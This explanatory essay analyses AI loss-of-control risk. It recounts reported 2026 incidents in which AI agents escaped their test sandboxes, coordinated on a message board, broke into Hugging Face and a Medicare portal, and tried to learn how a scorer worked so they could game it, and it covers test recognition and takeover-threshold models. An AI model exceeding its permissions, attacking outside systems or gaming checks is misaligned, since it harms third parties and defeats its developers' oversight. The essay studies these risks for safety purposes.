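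AISI cautioned that the tests took place in simplified settings and that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps undetected. At a 60 percent success rate per step, a model would get through five steps in a row only 8 percent of the time. The tests predate the models that finished AISI's networks. Better hacking would help a model reach protected weights and other people's servers, but it wouldn't obviously help it stay hidden for months.

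### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several of these abilities appeared together outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents (models that act through software tools) were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

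Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing the system around it.

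There had been warnings. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving notes for each other on a shared server meant for software packages. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents had overloaded the server, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the server offline and tightened the rules, but the people in charge of incident response didn't realise how significant the notes were. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

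On 8 July one agent started a new message board, and more than 50 others were using it within hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that METR classed as active on the board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

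Some agents acted as managers. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others recruited agents for experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' chances of passing. METR thinks the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, however long it ran. But the agents also got into conflicts, and METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

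In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

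Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on any task. METR's version fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution and could already produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They didn't submit the codes because they assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up.

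METR's inquiry had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

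The attack faded before OpenAI knew about it. A large share of the agents' runs stopped around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about further activity on its systems. It then stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

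On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access by using material that the earlier agents had left behind. Stopping every agent in a group therefore may not end the group's access, because similar agents run later in the same place can recover some of it.

### Other incidents in 2026

Later that July, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Mythos 5 targeted real software developers and tried to manipulate one of them. This is a small piece of evidence about persuasion, since it shows an attempt to deceive someone but no unusual skill at it. Both models were running without the filters that normally block dangerous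 requests.

In an earlier incident that became known only afterwards, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. On 19 June, running without the usual safeguards, it failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

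*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of them as critical but didn't discover them until months later. In November California sued the company, alleging that it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before anyone intervened.

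### Bad test conditions or the first parts of an escape

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that the abilities relevant to loss of control were still below the level needed. That judgement may no longer hold, because it came two months before AISI published its first Mythos Preview results and five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

One view is that the incidents were recoverable failures in badly configured tests. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that depended on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The models were running without the protections customers get. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards, its standard ChatGPT setup could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's main findings show no sign that they were trying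 to free themselves from OpenAI. The damage was limited, and the agents' part in it ended when their runs ended.

The other view is that the summer's events first showed the parts a serious escape would need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued this in a September essay. He wrote that in six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast assumes an enormous jump from 41 servers to the whole internet. Even if it came true, damage on that scale would fall in Stix and colleagues' middle band, bounded loss of control, unless people could never remove the botnet.

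Most of the reassuring points concern the third and fourth premises, whether systems will be inclined to escape and whether they will get the opportunity. They matter much less for the second. Switching off a filter doesn't teach a model to hack, so a break-in without safeguards still shows what the model can do. An impossible task may explain why agents looked for another way, but not how they got into a real company's production servers. The Medicare case also weakens the idea that only strange hacking tests produce this behaviour.

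The February judgement looks out of date for break-ins and coordination. The incidents also showed that agents can sustain a project for several days by passing work to each other, though that is still far short of several months. The judgement still seems right for the abilities as a whole, because several steps between these events and an irreversible loss of control are missing.

Most importantly, the agents reached the internet and ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models kept running on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. OpenAI's account of what they took from Hugging Face lists credentials, data and code, and does not mention copies of their own weights. To get beyond OpenAI's control, they would have had to copy those weights out, find enough specialised chips elsewhere to run them, and keep access to those chips by paying for them or stealing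 computing time unnoticed. The agents did use hijacked servers, but to carry out the attack rather than to run the models.

The copies would then have to survive. Suppose each running copy starts $b$ new copies a month, and defenders shut down a fraction $d$ of the existing ones. The number of copies changes by the fraction $b - d$ every month, so it grows only if $b$ is greater than $d$. With $b = 0.5$ and $d = 0.4$, it roughly triples in a year. If defenders raise $d$ to 0.6, it shrinks by almost three quarters. AISI's replication tests are relevant to $b$ because they show whether a model can start a copy at all, but they don't measure how quickly it could do so against opposition. The shutdown rate $d$ is even harder to estimate. Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders can be slow to notice a problem (OpenAI took about two months to document the Medicare breach), but they have never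 had to hunt for a model running on someone else's hardware, and would presumably try much harder once they knew about one.

To cause an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future, copies that nobody could delete would also need something that people can't switch off or do without, such as control of power grids or weapons, or the loyalty of enough humans. They would then have to keep it while governments tried to take it back. Neither AISI's tests nor the incidents come close to measuring whether they could do this.

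## Whether stronger models are more likely to act against their developers

A system that can break into networks won't necessarily try to, so the third premise needs an argument of its own. The usual one is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro put it forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). As an argument for catastrophe it goes roughly like this:

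1. A sufficiently capable AI agent has goals and chooses the actions that best achieve them.
2. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very intelligent system could want almost anything. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Some things help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, keeping the same goals and acquiring resources.
4. The agent will therefore probably pursue those things, whatever it ultimately wants.
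5. Humans can switch the agent off, and they use resources that it could use. If it pursues those things far enough, it will take power away from humans.

The philosopher Carlsmith, who has written some of the most detailed versions of the argument, set out its preconditions in a talk in September 2025. The agent has to plan coherently and understand how power would help. It has to care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. Running for president, for example, doesn't help someone who wants a coffee in the next five minutes. The agent's circumstances also have to make seeking power a better choice than the alternatives. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that commercial development will produce agents with the necessary planning ability and long-term goals by default. He treats their circumstances as easier to influence.

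### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument mathematically. It models an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an *optimal policy*, one that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being shut down, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. It will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. With a thousand such states, shutdown would get the highest reward in one in every thousand assignments.

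The theorem's claim about "most" reward functions is a claim about shuffles of this kind. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards if the reward function is $R$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, and averages over reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. More options mean more power, and optimal policies tend to keep options open.

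The theorem's main weakness is probably that it is about avoiding shutdown, not taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they said they had no formal account of when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone. The theorem also applies to optimal policies in small, idealised worlds. Real models are far from optimal, but this is probably a smaller problem because Turner later extended the reasoning to agents that pick at random among all plans that are good enough.

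Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting shuffles can predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A developer could then neutralise dangerous agents by adding more states to Dreamland. If that seems implausible, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

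Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what shuffled versions of them would favour. He could rob an old lady, blackmail her or murder her instead of helping her across the street, and most shuffles of his values would favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. Training, like upbringing, doesn't assign values at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. The theorem therefore supports worrying about goals that developers fail to control, but gives no estimate of how often they will fail.

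### From useful to worth pursuing

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is also weaker than it looks. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third, which is much stronger than the other two. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

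Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He then grants that an AI's desires might be a random draw from all possible desires, and works out what a rational agent would do. Between any two actions with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more actions, there is a slight bias towards those that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results averages over things the agent likes and dislikes, so it usually looks middling. An action with one sure result can look very good or very bad, so it is more likely to be the best option. In Gallow's example with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

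He also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such. A disruptive new agent might even leave *more* to chance by staying alive. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals either. If they are right, developers might find it easier to correct a system's goals after training.

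Gallow and Turner reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Turner's agent gets its reward for being in a state, regardless of how it got there, while Gallow's can also care about the route. For example, an agent that values calculating the digits of π might not want to stop to conquer the world, even if conquest would bring it more computers. Turner's assumption seems more accurate for current AI agents, at least where developers train them on checkable results, because a solution that passes the tests earns the reward however the agent found it. But neither random rewards nor random desires are a good model of training, because they describe an agent about which people know almost nothing, and developers know a fair amount about the agents they train.

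### When power is worth seeking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the argument. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one option offers everything that another does and much more, an agent with unknown goals will tend to take it. Often, though, it is impossible to say which option offers more.

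Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and leaves the other three at a sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose the first option, because it then gets something it likes for certain instead of five times in six. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should choose the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is then a half instead of a third. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

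The ambiguity disappears when power is absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict fairly little in a world where many powers compete and none can hope to dominate.

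This condition is itself a capability threshold, in the sense of a level at which the danger changes. Put the agent's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $u$ be what it expects if it behaves, $f$ what it gets if it tries to take over and fails, and $q$ its chance of success, with success worth about 1. Trying is the better bet when $q + (1-q)f > u$, or

$$q > \frac{u-f}{1-f}.$$

If a failed takeover is worth nothing to it, an agent that expects a payoff of 0.9 from behaving well would need a 90 percent chance of success to attempt one, while an agent that expects 0.1 would need only 10 percent. As capability raises the chance of success, $q$, an agent can go from behaving well to attempting a takeover without any change in its goals, so good behaviour by weaker models is poor evidence of how stronger models with the same goals will behave.

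The threshold also depends on the agent's surroundings. Carlsmith compares the agent to an office worker who could embezzle money, and whose employer relies partly on the worker's honesty but also on security and the law. For an AI, better defences lower $q$, and a good enough life without power raises the chance of success it would need before trying to seize power. Carlsmith worries that these incentives will weaken as AI systems become much more powerful than people. The calculation also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has no aversion to seizing power as such, though Tarsney notes that an agent might have one.

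Small-scale power has no such threshold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took administrator access for a limited purpose, which METR thought was to learn how a scorer worked. This is reasonable evidence that agents will acquire power when it helps with a task, but much weaker evidence that they would seek power over humanity, which would take far longer to get and be of little use for passing a test.

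### Three ways misbehaviour could change

Even if some systems are inclined to act against their developers, stronger ones could do so less often, about as often or more often. For a rough calculation, suppose developers and users run a model $n$ times a month, a fraction $p$ of the runs include a serious attempt to escape control, and a fraction $s$ of the attempts end in an irreversible loss of control. When the product is small, the hazard rate is about

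$$\lambda = n \times p \times s.$$

Thorstad argues that more capable AI systems misbehave less. Many standard examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Language models understand what people mean much better than these systems do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right reasons. He expects the range of errors about goals to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments.

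This is plausible for errors that come from misunderstanding. But a sensible answer to a question about morality is weak evidence about what an agent will do during a task. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, joined in despite recognising that it was unethical.

The failure rate could also stay constant while each failure does more damage. An agent that exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tasks is a nuisance if it can only delete files, but much worse if it can take over a network. Greater damage raises the hazard rate only if $s$ grows, meaning that more of the failures become irreversible.

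Misbehaviour would rise with capability if developers reward something slightly different from what they want, because stronger systems are better at finding the difference. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and which put a bucket over its head. An agent too weak to discover this trick would have had to water the tomatoes to earn its reward. Thorstad thinks such mistakes come mainly from writing goals as crude formulas, which a system that understands ordinary instructions may not need. But developers still train agents with automated scorers, which are crude formulas of this kind.

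Suppose a new generation of models is ten times as likely to succeed when it tries to escape, and people run it just as often as the last. The hazard rate rises tenfold if the rate of attempts stays constant and twentyfold if attempts become twice as common. It still doubles if attempts become five times rarer, and falls only if they become more than ten times rarer. So the hazard can rise even if stronger models misbehave less, and the third premise can still hold in the sense that matters for the hazard argument. But if $s$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is practically zero for every existing model, even a high rate of misbehaviour adds very little to the hazard today.

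### Random errors and consistent ones

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently, as a system with the wrong goal would, or at random. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model's errors can come from bias, where it gives the same wrong answer every time, or from variance, where its answer changes each time. One paper defines *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance. It tests Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions.

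The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

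Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be reassuring about the active form of loss of control, which needs sustained effort in one direction. If ten independent runs each have a 10 percent chance of going wrong in a particular way, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, whereas runs that share a consistent fault will all go wrong together.

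However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model improves. If a small model's error is 20 points of bias and 20 of variance, and a larger model's is 2 of bias and 8 of variance, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent although both kinds of error have fallen. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives were sound. They warn that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate, because better training removes the other errors but not that one.

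The Hugging Face attack looks much more like this exception than like a random accident. Nearly all the active agents joined in, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent, though their messages to each other presumably helped make them behave alike. Probing also became more common the longer agents worked, so in that case long runs produced a shared pattern of misbehaviour. But we can't tell from one incident how the pattern varies with capability.

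Comparisons between models have a different problem, because they can confuse ability with inclination. In AISI's July tests, only two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions. The other five may have been better behaved, or they may have been unable to do the same things. A model that can't break into a server won't be counted among those that did, so observed misbehaviour can rise with capability even if inclination doesn't change. To separate the two, researchers would have to count attempts, including those with no chance of success, on tasks that give every model the same incentive to misbehave.

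### What developers report about newer models

Developers have more data than outsiders, but they publish much of it as verbal ratings. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low" in *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the document released with the model, and "low" two months later in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. The change is consistent with a rising hazard, but overall risk depends on both what a model is inclined to do and what it could do, so a more capable model with the same inclinations could deserve the higher rating. The scale is also coarse, the ratings are the company's own judgement, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

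OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more direct evidence about behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026 but shelved it because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). A newer model in a flagship series can therefore misbehave badly enough for its developer to hold back its release, but showing that misbehaviour rises with capability would require comparing the model with its predecessors on the same tests. A shelved model can also still be used inside the company, and an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

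### Models that recognise tests

All of these measurements rely on the assumption that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, undermines this assumption. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that it made models less likely to misbehave covertly, so a low rate of misbehavior in a test may partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested.

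Suppose a model recognises a fraction $a$ of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate $p$ whenever it thinks the situation is real. Researchers will then measure

$$m = (1-a)\,p.$$

If $a$ rises from 2 to 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls by about 19 percent even if the model has not improved. That is a fairly modest distortion, but at 90 percent recognition the true rate would be ten times the measured one. Researchers could correct for this if they knew $a$, but it is hard to know because they mostly detect awareness from a model's written reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there. Tests for the most serious misbehaviour may also be the easiest to recognise, since they have to offer the model a conspicuous opportunity to do harm.

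A high rate of misbehavior in tests is worrying, but a low rate is ambiguous. The model may be well behaved, or it may be good at recognizing tests. More capable models are presumably better at recognizing them, so a falling rate across generations could reflect either better behavior or better detection. A model might also mistake a real system for a simulation and do damage it would otherwise avoid.

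More realistic tests would help, but they can't recreate a situation in which a takeover would succeed. Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous input" for a situation that gives an AI a real chance of disempowering humanity, and argues that developers have to get the AI's response right the first time, because they can't safely offer the opportunity as an experiment. An agent like the one in Tarsney's argument, for which only near-absolute power is worth the risk, could have no reason to misbehave in any test, even one it didn't recognise as a test.

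## How a capability threshold changes the hazard rate

If AI systems would attempt a takeover only when it was likely to succeed, the hazard rate could stay near zero for many generations of models and then jump. If many kinds of failure each become slightly more likely as models improve, the rate would climb gradually. A gradual climb would probably produce smaller accidents first, while a jump might come without warning.

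Let $c$ be capability, on whatever scale, and $\lambda(c)$ the monthly hazard rate once the best models have reached it. Most claims about AI and danger assume one of four shapes:

| Shape | Hazard rate | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\lambda(c) = a$ | Capability doesn't affect the danger |
| Steadily rising | $\lambda(c) = a\,e^{kc}$ | Every gain makes escape a little easier or more likely |
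| Switching on | $\lambda(c) = 0$ below $c^*$, and $b$ from $c^*$ upwards | Models lack an essential ability until they reach $c^*$ |
| Rising, then falling | $\lambda(c) = a\,c\,e^{-c/m}$, with its peak at $c = m$ | Protection starts late but eventually overtakes the danger |

If capability keeps growing at a steady pace, catastrophe is eventually certain under the first three shapes but not the fourth, whose cumulative hazard is finite. For example, if the fourth shape's rate peaks at 1 percent a month after two years, its cumulative hazard over all time is about 0.65, which gives a 48 percent probability of catastrophe.

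Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technology in general could follow this fourth shape. A richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety, so good policy can produce what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the hump-shaped curve economists have used to describe inequality. In their argument, policy brings the danger down, so someone who expects the same for AI has to explain who will pay for the protection and why it will come in time.

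We can't tell from the record so far which of these shapes is right, because four years without a catastrophe are almost equally likely under either. If the hazard rate had been 0.1 percent a month for the past four years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would have been 95 percent. If the hazard rate has been zero because AI hasn't reached the threshold yet, the chance was 100 percent.

### Lasting hazards and tipping points

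The claim that danger begins at some level of capability can mean two things. One is a *lasting hazard*, a state hazard that begins at that level. If its rate is $b$ per month, the cumulative hazard is $b$ times the number of months spent above the threshold.

Or they may mean a *tipping point*, a step hazard in which catastrophe strikes when capability first reaches a certain level. For example, a training run might produce the first system that is both able and inclined to seize control, and it does so. Nobody knows where this point is. Let $g(c)$ be the probability density for its location and $G(c)$ the probability that it lies at or below $c$. A world that has reached $c$ safely has ruled out everything up to $c$, which leaves a probability of $1 - G(c)$. The hazard for each further unit of capability is therefore

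$$h(c) = \frac{g(c)}{1 - G(c)}.$$

To get a rate per month, multiply this by the speed of progress:

$$\lambda = h(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}.$$

If capability stands still, the speed is zero and so is the hazard rate.

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a tipping point exists between 0 and 1 on the capability scale, with every location equally likely, and a 75 percent chance that there isn't one. Developers have reached 0.5 without a catastrophe. At the start, the chance of getting that far was 87.5 percent, and the chance that the tipping point lay between 0.5 and 0.6 was 2.5 percent. The risk of the next step of 0.1 is therefore 2.5/87.5, or about 2.9 percent. That risk is the same whether the step takes a month or a year, but the monthly hazard rate is about 12 times as high if it takes a month.

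Suppose developers take that step and then take no more. With a tipping point, the total risk from the step stays at 2.9 percent however long they wait. With a lasting hazard that also carries a 2.9 percent risk in its first year, the total reaches about 25 percent after ten years.

Both ideas have a history in environmental economics. Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976) models catastrophes that reduce a society's consumption to zero, either temporarily, as with radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, or permanently. Tsur and Zemel's *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* credits Cropper with introducing models of disasters that outside conditions, such as disease or bad weather, can trigger at any time. The state of the resource affects how likely these disasters are, but no state is completely safe. Tsur and Zemel contrast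 them with disasters that happen as soon as a resource, such as the water in a lake, falls to an unknown critical level. Their formula for this second kind is the mirror image of the one above, because the danger lies below the current level instead of above it.

The best policy differs between the two cases. When the critical level is unknown, Tsur and Zemel find a range of levels at which a planner should stay put, since staying put removes the risk. A planner who stops short of the critical level never finds out whether stopping was necessary. When outside conditions trigger the disaster, this range disappears, because past safety at a level doesn't guarantee future safety there. If the hazard rate is the same at every level, a fixed penalty for disaster, however large, doesn't affect where the planner should settle. For AI, this means a high hazard rate justifies stopping at a lower capability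 only if the rate is lower there.

In Tsur and Zemel's model, crossing the unknown critical level triggers disaster immediately, but an AI catastrophe might take months to develop or become visible. Holding capability constant therefore avoids risk only if developers learn quickly that the last step was safe. In the example above, suppose capability rises by 0.1 a month and a catastrophe becomes visible six months after developers pass the tipping point. After five months, capability reaches 0.5 and developers have learned nothing about whether they have passed it. There is still a 12.5 percent chance that they have, in which case stopping may not help.

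A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a post on the EA Forum, shows how far intuitions differ. It asks what would happen if growth halted for 1,000 years. In the post's model, as the commenter understands it, the hazard rate would stay fixed and the risk of extinction would keep accumulating. The commenter expected the rate to fall close to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. Both effects can be present at once. If $s(c)$ is the lasting hazard at capability $c$, the total rate is

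$$\lambda = s(c) + h(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}.$$

A halt removes only the second term. For AI, the first term could even grow during a halt in training, as people give existing models more tools and access.

### How smooth progress can produce a sharp threshold

Gradual gains in reliability can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, as in the earlier example of a task with 100 steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave a simple account of this in terms of time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. This would make sense if long tasks are chains of steps, as in the earlier example.

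With a constant failure rate $r$, the chance of completing a task of length $L$ is $e^{-rL}$. The 50% time horizon $T$ is the length at which this equals one half, so $r = \ln 2 / T$ and

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-L/T}.$$

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive material. If a plan for escaping human control would take a skilled human 100 hours, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of success. The chance would be 1.3 percent with a 16-hour horizon and 58 percent with a 128-hour horizon. The three doublings from 16 to 128 hours would take about 13 months at the pace METR has measured since 2023. Each doubling halves the failure rate per hour of the task, but the doublings before 16 hours make almost no difference to this plan's chance of success.

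Repeated attempts make the threshold sharper. If agents can make 100 independent attempts, and failures don't set them back or alert anyone, doubling their horizon from 8 to 16 hours raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 1.7 to 73 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and defenders would learn from some of them, so the actual change would probably be less abrupt.

The horizon is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If very long tasks have a similar plateau,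 a modest improvement could get models past it in one generation. If difficulty rises more steeply there, the three doublings could take much longer than 13 months. METR has too few long tasks to show which is more likely.

### Testing the constant failure rate

If an agent's failure rate is constant, the length of task it completes 80% of the time should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that the 80% lengths were typically four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25.

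Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is 0.09. The 50% figure is uncertain, but METR raised it by 11 percent after moving to a larger set of tasks. That increase would widen the gap unless the 80% horizon rose too.

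A more flexible formula can match both of the model's horizons. The *stretched exponential*, also called the Weibull curve, adds an exponent $\kappa$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(L/T)^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is the constant failure rate again. An exponent below 1 makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons imply an exponent of about 0.48, and the 100-hour plan then looks quite different:

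| 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate | Success with an exponent of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.02% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 1.3% | 19% |
| 32 hours | 11% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 34% | 42% |
| 128 hours | 58% | 54% |

As the time horizon grows from 16 to 128 hours, the chance of success rises 44-fold with a constant failure rate but less than threefold with the exponent of 0.48. The threshold is much more gradual in the second case, mostly because success rates are higher at short horizons. This isn't good news for the present, because agents that succeed one time in ten would be dangerous if they could keep trying.

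These figures are only illustrative. They are extrapolated from two horizons of a single model to a task 20 times as long as its 50% horizon. Nobody knows whether an escape would take a human 100 hours, or whether it would resemble the software tasks in METR's tests, where no defender works against the agent.

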